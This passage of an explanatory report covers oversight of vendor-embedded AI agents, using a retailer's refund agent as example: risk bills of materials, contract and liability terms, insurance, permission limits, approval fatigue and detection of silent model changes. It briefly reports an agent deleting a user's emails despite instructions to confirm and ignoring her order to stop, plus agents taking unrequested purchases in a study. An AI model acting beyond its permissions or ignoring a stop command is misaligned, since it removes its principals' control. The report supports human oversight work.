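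They described 13 open-source agents in this format, including coding agents such as Aider and OpenHands, document-search agents, and multi-agent systems. They also wrote 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as leaked memory or a risky action taken without approval. For each category, they decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk, then checked which kinds of list contain those fields.

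| Kind of list | Applicable risk categories a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|
| SBOM-like | 10.5% |
| AI-BOM-like | 20.9% |
| AgentRiskBOM | 100% |

The 100% score is partly a result of the study's design. Dutta and Moharir chose the categories, chose the fields that each category needs, and built a format containing those fields. To notice a missing approval step, for example, a reviewer needs the approval rules, the agent's autonomy level, the risk of its tools and the approval logs, all of which AgentRiskBOM records. The researchers say their format does not cover where training data came from, so a category that depended on this would have lowered its score and favoured AI-BOMs. None of the 14 categories covers an agent that simply makes bad decisions, such as refusing valid refunds.

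The low scores for existing lists are more informative, though the exact percentages also depend on the chosen categories. An SBOM has no field for an approval rule, and the G7's 50 fields show that lists designed for AI have the same gap. The comparison may be slightly unfair to some AI-BOMs, because the researchers gave them no credit for recording prompts, while *MCP Pitfall Lab* describes AI-BOM work that records them.

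Dutta and Moharir also tested whether a program could spot changes in an agent's powers. They made 33 random changes to the 13 records, such as adding a tool, turning off logging or removing an approval step. The program compared the old and new versions, found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. This is to be expected when comparing two structured files, but it is useful because a customer could run such a comparison after every update at almost no cost. However, the researchers changed the records, not the agents. If a vendor raised the refund agent's powers without updating its record, the program would not detect the change.

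The format therefore depends on vendors declaring permissions truthfully and completely, as Dutta and Moharir acknowledge. An entry can be false by mistake, for example if an engineer adds a tool and forgets to update the record, or if the person who fills it in doesn't know that an old access key still works. Outsiders can compare an open-source agent's record with its code, but the refund agent's vendor writes the record and controls nearly everything a customer would need to check it.

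The study also gave each agent a risk score. The researchers compared their scoring formula with one that used different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents in a fairly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order), but they gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only 46% of the agents. A customer could use the score to decide which agents to review first, but a rule such as "block every agent rated High" would block different agents depending on the formula.

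### The refund agent before and after an update

Suppose the vendor had first released the refund agent with a limit of $50, and a later update brought both a new model and the present $200 limit. A full record of the agent might have changed like this:

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platform version | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Model | Version 4 from the model developer | **Version 5** from the same developer |
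| System prompt | Hash beginning 7c1e | Hash beginning 7c1e |
| Tools | Read messages, look up orders, issue refunds | Read messages, look up orders, issue refunds |
| Largest refund without approval | $50 | **$200** |
| Refunds above the limit | Staff decide | Staff decide |

The retailer would have noticed different changes depending on which list it received:

| Kind of list | New model | Higher refund limit |
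|---|---|---|
| SBOM | Only if the vendor lists the model as a component | No. Even if the vendor lists the configuration file, the SBOM needn't give its contents. |
| G7 SBOM for AI | Yes, from the model's version and date | No. The system's version or date may change, but no field gives the limit. |
| AgentRiskBOM | Yes, from the model's version | Only if the vendor states the amount under permissions or approval rules |

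The higher limit raises the agent's maximum monthly payout from $250,000 to $1 million. A retailer with only the G7 list would know to recheck the new model's decisions, but it could miss this increase.

AgentRiskBOM could miss it too, because the format has no field for a sum of money. A vendor might accurately describe the agent's permission as "issue refunds up to the approval limit" both before and after the update, and a program comparing the two records would find no difference. The retailer should ask for the amount, along with the model's version, a hash of the system prompt and a list of what each tool may change. These four entries are enough to catch both changes, and the hash lets the vendor keep its prompt secret.

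The retailer can check the limit itself, using a test request for $201 and its own refund accounts, but it can't check the prompt's hash because it never sees the prompt. An independent auditor with access to the vendor's servers could calculate the hash of the prompt in use and compare it with the hash the vendor declared.

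## Contract terms and insurance

If the refund agent costs the retailer money, the retailer's contract with the vendor largely determines how much it can recover, which is usually very little. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at a year's fees, exclude many of the losses an agent could cause, and make the customer responsible for the agent's output. Some customers can negotiate better terms, and insurance may cover part of the remaining loss.

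### What a standard contract promises

Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) is the standard contract of a large vendor of embedded agents. These are the terms that matter most when an agent goes wrong:

| Term | What it does | Salesforce's version of 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Makes a promise about the product | The service will "perform materially in accordance with the applicable Documentation" |
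| Exclusive remedy | Limits what the customer gets if the vendor breaks the warranty | The customer can end the contract and recover prepaid fees for the remaining term |
| Disclaimer | Rules out promises that the contract doesn't make | No implied warranties, such as fitness for a particular purpose |
| Liability cap | Sets the most one party must pay the other | The amount the customer paid for the service concerned in the 12 months before the first incident |
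| Excluded losses | Rules out some kinds of loss, even below the cap | Lost profits, revenue and goodwill, business interruption and indirect losses |
| Indemnity | Covers claims that outsiders bring | Salesforce covers claims that its service infringes intellectual property. The customer covers claims arising from its data or its unlawful use of the service. |
| Preview terms | Set weaker terms for unfinished features | Beta features come "as is", without any warranty |

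The cap on liability and the exclusion of some losses protect both companies. Most contracts for online software set the cap at 12 months of fees, according to *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* by TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

A warranty based on documentation works well for ordinary software, where the documentation describes what each function does. For Agentforce, the documentation includes Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), which warns that AI output may be unpredictable, inaccurate or harmful. It adds: "Customer assumes all responsibility for such output." An agent that refuses valid refunds could therefore be working as documented. The customer would have a better claim if the user guide set a $200 refund limit and the agent refunded $500.

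Salesforce can also update the documentation during the contract. It promises not to materially reduce the service's overall functionality or security, but a customer that gets an agent it didn't want can't easily rely on that promise, because the agent adds functionality.

Salesforce also makes the customer responsible for the output's compliance with the usage policies of the model developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Salesforce may suspend or end the service after a breach. Under similar terms, the retailer could lose its help desk if the vendor's prompt, which the retailer has never seen, led the agent to break the rules of a model developer the retailer has no contract with.

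Another clause could hinder testing. Salesforce doesn't let customers access its services for purposes of "monitoring their availability, performance or functionality", or for other benchmarking. Salesforce probably meant the clause for competitors, since it appears next to a ban on their access, but the wording covers everyone. A customer that plans to send weekly test requests to an agent should get written permission first.

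### What the retailer could recover

Suppose the help-desk vendor uses the same terms. The retailer pays $240,000 a year, so that is the cap.

| Loss | Amount | Most the vendor would pay | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $48,000 | $48,000 | $0 |
| A claim by shoppers | $1,500,000 | $240,000 | $1,260,000 |

The first loss comes from 600 wrong refunds of $80 each, or 1% of the 60,000 requests the agent handles in a year. The second could happen if the agent sent shoppers' personal details to strangers. The cap binds only the retailer and the vendor, so it doesn't reduce what the shoppers can claim from the retailer.

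The retailer may not recover even the $48,000. It would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and if the vendor broke only the documentation warranty, the retailer's remedy would be to end the contract. With six months left, it would get back $120,000 in prepaid fees for the service it would no longer receive, but nothing for the $48,000 loss. It would also have to find a new help desk.

The $1.5 million claim falls outside an indemnity that covers only intellectual property. The retailer could argue that the vendor broke its promise to safeguard customer data, but the vendor might reply that the shoppers' claim is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. The $240,000 in the table is therefore the best case.

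The liability cap can be lower than a full year's fees because it depends on what the customer has already paid. A retailer that paid $20,000 a month and suffered a loss after three months would have a cap of $60,000. If the vendor sold the agent as a separate service, it could argue that only the agent's fees count. For free services, Salesforce accepts no liability, or at most $1,000 where the law doesn't allow a complete exclusion. A customer that receives an agent at no extra charge therefore has reason to ask whether the vendor treats it as part of the paid product.

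### How many contracts include a warranty

Only 17% of AI contracts warrant that the product will work as documented, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally, according to Olga Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*. Mack, an affiliate of Stanford's CodeX centre, took the figures from TermScout, which gave her limited, anonymised access to data from thousands of IT service agreements.

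The AI figure comes from "a sampling" of AI vendors' contracts, not from those thousands of agreements, and Mack compared it with the figure for traditional software contracts. She did not report how many AI contracts she sampled or how she chose them. A small sample alone wouldn't explain the gap. If Mack had picked only 30 AI contracts at random, the true share would probably lie between about 7% and 34%, still below 42%. But contracts on a rating platform may differ from those that most companies sign.

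In the same article, vendors commit to complying with all applicable laws in 17% of AI contracts (a separate figure from the first 17%), compared with 36% of online software contracts. The gap is much smaller for liability caps, which 88% of AI vendors and 81% of software vendors use.

The warranty figure may not describe embedded agents well. Buyers of standalone AI products sign an AI vendor's contract, but an embedded agent is usually covered by the contract for the software it is part of. Salesforce's contract, for example, includes the warranty. For embedded agents, the more common problem is probably that the warranty promises little about the quality of the agent's decisions.

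### What coding agents' terms require of users

Two 2026 studies examined the terms for AI coding tools in detail. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analysed 14 policy documents covering nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains AI Assistant. Two researchers independently read the documents, last accessed on 12 February 2026, and classified the clauses on ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

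Vendors generally give users rights in the output and make them responsible for its correctness and legality. GitHub, for instance, requires users to ensure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe other people's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms also make users bear the risk of "actions", which include operating software, so the terms cover agents as well as text generation.

The terms differ more on who pays when an outsider sues. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover certain claims against the company. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims about output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. It excludes beta services from this protection.

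The terms Treude reviewed treat whatever the agent does as the user's own act. Treude concludes that this makes sense when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent carries out many steps alone. The sample is less informative for businesses because it includes some consumer terms, such as Anthropic's liability cap of $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater. A company with a negotiated contract may have quite different protection.

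In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the terms with how the products work. They collected 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven providers and the product documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They then followed a piece of code through nine steps, from assigning the task to deploying the result, and recorded who may act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

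Cursor makes users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate them itself and record an approval. When a change is merged into the main code, two of the four tools require a person to take part, one lets an agent approve changes below a risk threshold that the customer sets, and one only recommends a check.

Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation describing a record that would show a user had done the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for example, records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change. A second person independently classified the checking mechanisms, and the two sets of results agreed well. Claims that something is missing are harder to establish, and other readers refuted five of the eight such claims in the study. The revised paper keeps the finding about the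 missing record, but a customer should still ask its own vendor whether such a record exists.

The same duty would be expensive for the retailer, because checking all the agent's decisions would take roughly one full-time employee and cancel much of the benefit of having the agent. If the retailer checks only some of them, it should keep its own record of which ones, because the vendor could otherwise argue that it checked none.

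### Who controls the agent and who bears the consequences

*Agentic AI*, a briefing the law firm Clifford Chance published on 9 February 2026, argues that many technology contracts are contradictory because the supplier largely controls whether the agent behaves properly within the permissions the customer has set, but the customer bears the consequences if that behaviour breaks the law. If the refund agent treated shoppers with foreign surnames worse than others, the retailer would have to explain this to a regulator, even though the vendor held the prompt and most of the logs.

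Older contracts make this harder because they contain little on a customer's right to see logs, stop an agent or get the supplier's help with an investigation. They also tend to exclude the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause. Clifford Chance's examples are lost profits from a mispriced product, a regulator's fine and a database deleted by a coding agent. Some laws override such exclusions, including certain rules on data protection, employment and consumer rights.

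Vendors reply, Mack reports, that a rigid warranty would be hard to honour because AI systems are probabilistic. They can also fairly point out that the customer chooses the permissions and writes the refund policy. One faulty update can also affect every customer at once. If it exposed each of 1,000 customers to a $1.5 million claim, a vendor without a liability cap could owe $1.5 billion, more than six times the $240 million those customers pay it each year.

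These are good reasons for having some cap and for not guaranteeing every decision, but they don't prevent a vendor from warranting the parts of the agent that ordinary code controls. The vendor can make sure that the agent never pays more than $200, that the stop switch works and that the log records every refund. For the agent's decisions, the vendor could promise an error rate. Mack suggests linking warranties to performance measures, with remedies such as service credits or retraining the model. The retailer's vendor might promise that no more than 1% of decisions in a monthly sample will be wrong, and reduce the next bill if it misses that target.

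### Delta and the CrowdStrike update

Delta Air Lines is testing in court whether a liability cap protects a vendor that ships a faulty update. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a configuration update that crashed Windows computers around the world, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta put its loss at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said the company's liability should be less than $10 million (Associated Press, *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame*, 2024).

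Delta and CrowdStrike sued each other on 25 October 2024. Delta filed in a Georgia state court, and CrowdStrike asked a federal court to rule that it owed only what the contract provided, as ASIS International reported. CrowdStrike also blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's outdated systems, since other major airlines were operating almost normally the next day. Vendors of AI agents could make a similar argument against a customer that took weeks to notice wrong refunds.

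In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, she found Delta's allegations sufficient for a claim of gross negligence, a far more serious lack of care than an ordinary mistake. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. The claim matters because courts often refuse to enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence.

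The judge also let Delta's computer trespass claim proceed, because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates. She narrowed its fraud claim and was not persuaded by its general arguments for damages beyond those the contract allows. CrowdStrike's lawyer said he was confident the contract would cap any remaining claims at a few million dollars.

The court has not yet decided whether the cap applies. Delta and CrowdStrike were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported its results for the quarter ending 30 April 2026. The company said it couldn't estimate its possible losses from claims over the update. It had offered settlements to some customers, but the total was too small to matter to its accounts and its insurance covered all of it. Customers' claims have cost CrowdStrike little so far, but a judgment for Delta could cost it a lot.

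Passengers have had less success than Delta in suing CrowdStrike. A federal judge dismissed their claims in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. The judge relied on a law that limits state regulation of airlines, so the result gives little indication of how shoppers' claims would fare. But his reasoning supports one of the arguments for caps. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* reports that he expected vendors facing such claims to change their services for airlines and charge them more.

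Delta's trespass claim also gives the retailer a reason to set the refund agent to "disabled" explicitly if it doesn't want the agent. If the vendor turned the agent on anyway, the retailer could show that it had refused. The retailer would probably need to argue breach of contract rather than trespass, though, because the agent runs on the vendor's servers, whereas CrowdStrike's update went onto Delta's computers. Suing would also make less financial sense for the retailer than for Delta, because legal costs could use up much of what the retailer hoped to recover.

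### Clauses worth asking for

Several law firms have published advice on contracts for AI agents. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI* uses a customer-support agent that issues refunds as its example. The table adapts some of the usual recommendations to the retailer and adds terms for updates. The periods and amounts are illustrative.

| Clause | What the retailer would ask for |
|---|---|
| Notice | 45 days' warning of a new agent, model, tool or refund limit |
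| Right to refuse or delay | New agents stay off until the retailer turns them on, and refusing one doesn't affect the rest of the service |
| Permitted actions | A list of what the agent may do, with the vendor paying for anything outside it |
| Stopping the agent | A switch the retailer can use at any hour, and help from the vendor during an incident |
| Logs | A record of every refund decision, kept for two years and available on request |
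| Audit | Permission to test the agent, and access to the results of any independent audit |
| Incident notice | A report within 48 hours of the vendor discovering a fault that affects refunds |
| Higher cap | A separate cap of three years' fees for losses that the agent causes |

Lander & Rogers recommends requiring the supplier to keep comprehensive logs for a specified period. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* advises defining the agent's permitted actions and the vendor's liability for unauthorised ones, and combining these terms with technical limits on what the agent can access.

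Bristows raises a harder case, in which the agent stays within its technical permissions but does something the customer never intended. If the agent refunds $150 for a delivery that wasn't late, it has used a permitted tool and stayed within the $200 limit, so a list of permitted actions wouldn't help the retailer. The retailer could instead attach its refund policy to the contract and have the vendor pay for refunds that clearly break the policy, above an agreed error rate.

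A cap of three years' fees would be $720,000, leaving $780,000 of the larger claim uncovered. To cover all of it, the retailer would need a cap of more than six years' fees. A higher cap would not help the retailer recover the $48,000 if the exclusive remedy stayed in place. The contract should therefore state that wrong refunds count as a direct loss and that the retailer can recover them without ending its subscription.

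Large customers have the best chance of getting these clauses. Clifford Chance expects room to negotiate where the agent is high-value or custom-built, or where the customer pays the supplier a lot across all its contracts. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may be unable to negotiate, although the firm expects standard terms to improve as they did for earlier online software. The firm advises all customers to insist at least on terms that let them meet their own legal duties. Government buyers can sometimes make certain clauses a condition of purchase.

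A retailer paying $240,000 a year probably can't get every clause in the table. Notice, logs and a stop switch should be easiest to get, because the vendor can build them once and offer them to every customer. A higher liability cap adds to the vendor's risk with each customer that gets one, so the vendor will resist or charge for it. The retailer would do better to bargain for the right to refuse new agents, which prevents losses, than for a higher cap that would cover only some of them.

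Whether a negotiated clause applies also depends on which document contains it. Salesforce treats extra terms in a customer's purchase order as void, but an order form that both companies accept takes precedence over the main agreement. Salesforce subscriptions renew for another year unless one party gives at least 30 days' notice. Under similar terms, the retailer should start negotiating several months before renewal, while it still has time to move to another vendor.

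### What insurance may cover

The retailer's own insurance could cover some of the $1.26 million, but insurers dispute large claims too. United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for business it lost in the CrowdStrike outage. In July 2026 its insurer, Homesite, asked a federal court to rule that Homesite owed nothing (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). Homesite argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Insurance normally doesn't cover losses that someone else has already paid for, so the retailer's insurer would probably deduct anything the vendor pays.

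An agent's mistakes can also go uninsured even when a company holds several policies. Cyber insurance typically covers attacks and system failures, so it may not pay when the refund agent runs normally but makes bad decisions. Crime insurance may cover losses when a fraudster tricks the agent, but probably not losses from mistakes that involve no fraud. Liability insurance covers claims by outsiders, such as the shoppers' $1.5 million, but not the $48,000 that the retailer overpaid.

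Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI, and the retailer could lose that cover at renewal without having bought any AI product.

Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 audit standard, combines its audits with insurance for agents. Insurers need evidence of how well an agent normally performs before they can price such a policy, and the vendor is better placed than the retailer to provide that evidence. The vendor could therefore insure the agent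 once for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription.

Before its insurance renews, the retailer should ask its broker in writing whether each policy covers an agent that a supplier added to existing software. It should also tell the insurer that the agent can spend money without approval, because an insurer may refuse a claim if the policyholder failed to disclose an important risk.

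## Limiting the agent and testing it after updates

Contracts and insurance pay for a loss after it happens, and often cover only part of it. To prevent losses, a customer can limit what the agent is able to do and retest it when the vendor changes it. The customer usually chooses the limits, but the vendor's software enforces most of them. A fault in that software can defeat a limit the customer set correctly, as happened with confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

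### Six limits, from strongest to weakest

| Limit | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the agent off | Vendor | The agent still runs somewhere the switch doesn't cover |
| Restrict who may use it | Vendor, using the customer's list of users | It can still do harm for the people who have access |
| Restrict its data and tools | Vendor, or the customer for its own systems | The agent has more access than its job requires |
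| Cap amounts | Vendor, or the customer's payment provider | Many small payments add up |
| Require approval | Vendor holds the action, customer's staff decide | Staff approve without checking |
| Pause it | Vendor, after the customer notices a problem | The money has already gone |

Blocking an agent prevents mistakes only where the block applies, so the customer has to make sure it covers every place where the agent runs. When an administrator blocks an agent built in Copilot Studio, the block applies in Copilot, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft applications. If the agent was built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, the block affects only Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft.

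Restricting who may use the agent reduces the number of people who can trigger a mistake. Microsoft lets administrators open agents to everyone (the default), to nobody, or to chosen users and groups, but they can only block two of its own agents, Researcher and Analyst, for the whole organisation. On ServiceNow's platform, access control lists determine which employees can start an agent, but ServiceNow warns that the lists don't control what the agent does once it is running. The retailer might restrict the refund agent to shoppers who have logged in.

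The customer can also reduce the data the agent reads and the tools it uses. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* describes how administrators give an agent topics, such as order management, and a set of predefined actions. The actions limit the agent more reliably than the topics do, because the model can misjudge whether a message fits a topic, but an agent with no action for changing delivery addresses can't change one. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey reported by Baron (2026), 74% of organisations agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey's sponsor sells access management for agents.

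A cap on amounts lets the agent act but limits the cost of its mistakes. The Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce controls above apply to users, data and tools, so a dollar limit usually has to come from the product that issues the refunds. The vendor should enforce it in ordinary code, because a model may not follow a limit that exists only in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

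A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total. At 5,000 requests a month, the refund agent could pay out about $33,000 a day without exceeding its $200 limit per refund. A daily cap of $20,000 would cut that maximum by 40% and still cover the roughly $13,000 the agent would pay on an average day if it granted every request. A cap per order would stop a shopper from collecting several refunds for the same vase. The retailer may also be able to set a limit with its payment provider, which would apply even if the vendor's cap failed.

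Pausing the agent manually is the weakest limit because somebody has to notice the problem first. If the agent began refunding every request at 6 pm on a Friday and nobody noticed until 9 am on Monday, it would handle about 440 requests and pay out $35,000, assuming requests arrived evenly. An automatic pause, triggered when refunds reach the daily cap, would also work at weekends. It should hold any refunds already queued and send new requests to staff.

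Many companies doubt that they could stop an agent in time. Only 29% of organisations in Baron's survey were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, heard the same worry in ten interviews with governance practitioners, one of whom asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Both researchers work for Credo AI, a governance company.

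### Whose access the agent uses

An agent's access depends on the account it runs under, which may be an employee's or its own. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes both options. By default, the agent runs as the logged-in employee who started it. It can instead run as a dedicated "AI user", whose roles stay the same no matter who starts the agent. Salesforce's employee agents act as the person they are helping, so a manager and a junior colleague can see different data through the same agent.

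| | Employee's access | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | Whatever the employee can, unless an administrator reduces it | Whatever an administrator grants it |
| Name in the audit log | The employee | The agent, ideally with the person who started it |
| Running unattended | May fail when the employee's login expires | Works without anyone logged in |
| Stopping it | May also cut off the employee | Disable the agent's account |
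| Main danger | An executive's agent can reach far more than its task needs | A user can obtain data through the agent that they couldn't open themselves |

Glean, a workplace-search company, makes a similar comparison in its documentation. When an agent uses an employee's identity, the audit log records its actions as the employee's. In Baron's survey, 68% of organisations couldn't very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The survey also found that 36% gave agents their own identities, 43% used shared accounts and 31% let agents work under a person's identity, with some organisations using more than one of these arrangements.

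Vendors have ways to reduce both dangers in the table's last row. ServiceNow's "role masking" gives an agent only some of the roles of the employee it is working for. The setting became mandatory in a recent release, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. Agents built with a Microsoft toolkit can do only what both they and the user have permission to do (Microsoft). For example, an HR agent with permission to read employees' salaries couldn't read them for an intern who lacked that permission.

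An agent can also run with its builder's access. A healthcare practitioner told Elsayed and Jones that this could expose patients' records if an employee who is allowed to see them builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague could then read the records through the agent.

A separate identity is the better choice for the refund agent because the shoppers who use it have no employee accounts for it to use. Its account should only be able to read orders and issue refunds. The retailer could disable that account without locking out any staff. In November, Microsoft announced similar controls that let security staff restrict a risky agent on an employee's own computer without changing the employee's access.

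### Why approval weakens

Under an approval rule, the software holds an action until an employee accepts or rejects it. ServiceNow calls this supervised mode. The rule prevents mistakes only if the employee checks each request, which becomes less likely as the number of requests grows. If 1% of the refund agent's 5,000 decisions were wrong, an employee in a hurry could approve them all without checking and be right 99% of the time, but would let 50 mistakes through.

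Much of the evidence for approval fatigue comes from people who use agents on their own computers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a vendor shouldn't take it as a sign of growing trust.

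People also approve unwanted actions when they have seen few prompts. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on those an AI model flagged. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

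| Group | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided on flagged actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The group with the most prompts blocked the most unrequested actions, so the experiment gives no evidence of fatigue, though 18 prompts may be too few to cause it. That group still let through 40% of the unrequested actions. Participants who set rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The participants had no real money at stake. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third group, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

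If the retailer's staff caught wrong refunds at the best rate in the experiment, about 20 of the 50 would still go through each month. Staff might do better because they can check the order, or worse after reviewing many requests. The retailer could measure this by occasionally adding a wrong refund to the queue and counting how often staff reject it.

It should also ask for fewer approvals. If one request in ten involved more than $150, and only those needed approval, staff would check 500 a month, which would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. The approval screen should show the order, the reason for the refund and any earlier refunds on it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. This would help an employee notice that the agent was about to issue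 a third $150 refund on a $200 order.

### Controls that cost extra

An organisation needs licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot or Agent 365 before its administrators can manage agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center (Microsoft). Agent 365, the console that also covers other vendors' agents, costs $15 per user per month. It is included in Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle that costs $99 per user per month and also contains Copilot and further security products. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, lists discounts of 10% to 15% on E7 for some buyers until 31 December 2026.

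Agent 365 alone would cost a retailer with 100 licensed employees $18,000 a year, or 7.5% of what the retailer pays for its help desk. According to the independent analysts Directions on Microsoft (2026), E7 costs $15 per user per month less than its parts bought separately. That saving equals the price of Agent 365, so a company that would buy the other parts anyway effectively gets Agent 365 for free.

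Before E7 went on sale, Directions on Microsoft reported that Microsoft expected companies to license agents much like employees, because agents would need identities, email accounts and storage. A console that works across many vendors' products is also expensive to build and maintain. If Microsoft included it in every subscription, companies with few agents would subsidize those with many.

The objection is that vendors add agents customers didn't ask for, sometimes on by default, and then charge for the means to control them. Small customers are the most likely to go without these controls. It would be reasonable for each vendor to include the controls for its own agent in the basic price and to charge for managing other companies' agents. The retailer shouldn't have to pay extra to lower a refund limit the vendor chose.

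### Staged release and frozen versions

If a new version wrongly refunded 5% of requests, releasing it to everyone at once would cause 250 wrong refunds at the retailer in a month, compared with 25 if a staged release began with a tenth of the requests. But the smaller release produces less evidence, so a rare fault may appear only after the vendor has expanded it.

A customer can sometimes start testing even earlier. Microsoft's Frontier programme, for example, gives organisations access to AI features before general release. But the vendor may still change a preview, so a customer that tests one should repeat the tests on the final version.

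Freezing a version, often called pinning, keeps a customer on the same model until they choose to move. Software companies that connect directly to a model through an API, an interface for other programs, can often do this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers typically offer fixed versions. The retailer has no such connection, and its vendor chooses the model. If customers could freeze it, the vendor would have to test every change against every old version still in use. The model developer will also eventually retire the old model.

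The settings customers get may be too coarse to freeze a model version. Microsoft's (2026) control for outside models applies to each provider as a whole, so an administrator can't use it to keep one Claude model and refuse the next. GitHub's one-year support for certain models comes closer to what a cautious customer would want.

The agent can change even if its model is frozen, because the vendor can still rewrite the system prompt or change the tools. Staying on an old model also means missing any improvements in newer models' resistance to manipulation. The retailer could instead ask the vendor to run the old and new versions side by side for 30 days. It could then test the new version before relying on it, and the vendor wouldn't have to maintain the old one indefinitely.

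### Detecting a change that nobody announced

Researchers have found ways to detect from outside when a model has changed. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to each model every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they compared the average probabilities from 24 requests with those from the previous 24 and flagged only large jumps.

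Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. An endpoint is the address at which a provider offers a particular model. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

The researchers had no independent record to check most of these results against. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. A flagged change could be a new model or the same model running on different hardware or software.

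This method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large gateway. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) needed only the text of the replies. They searched for short inputs on which a model was almost evenly split between two replies, since even a small change to the model would make it favour one of them. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched a provider's public changelog, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

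Hourly checks by this second method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. They could also help honest companies find faults in their own systems. Chauvin and colleagues recount that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 worsened Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

A provider could also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that uses a few hundred requests to detect when a different model writes 10% of the replies. The test kept false alarms within its chosen limit on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints in the study. A dishonest provider could still recognise test requests and answer them with the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns.

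The retailer can't easily use any of these methods, because its messages reach the model only after the help desk has added a prompt and tools. The vendor can use them at little cost, and the retailer could ask it to monitor its model developer and report what it finds. But the methods detect only that a model has changed, so somebody has to test the whole agent to learn whether the new model makes worse refund decisions.

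### How consistently agents repeat a task

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent is reliable, because it can handle a request correctly once and fail on the next attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, using 507 business tasks in retail, travel, insurance, banking IT and consulting support. In a typical retail task, a simulated customer asks for a refund on part of an order. The agent has to find the right item, check that it is eligible, and change only that record. The researchers gave 18 models 20 attempts at each task and inspected the database after every attempt, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming success.

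| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks on which all 20 attempts succeeded |
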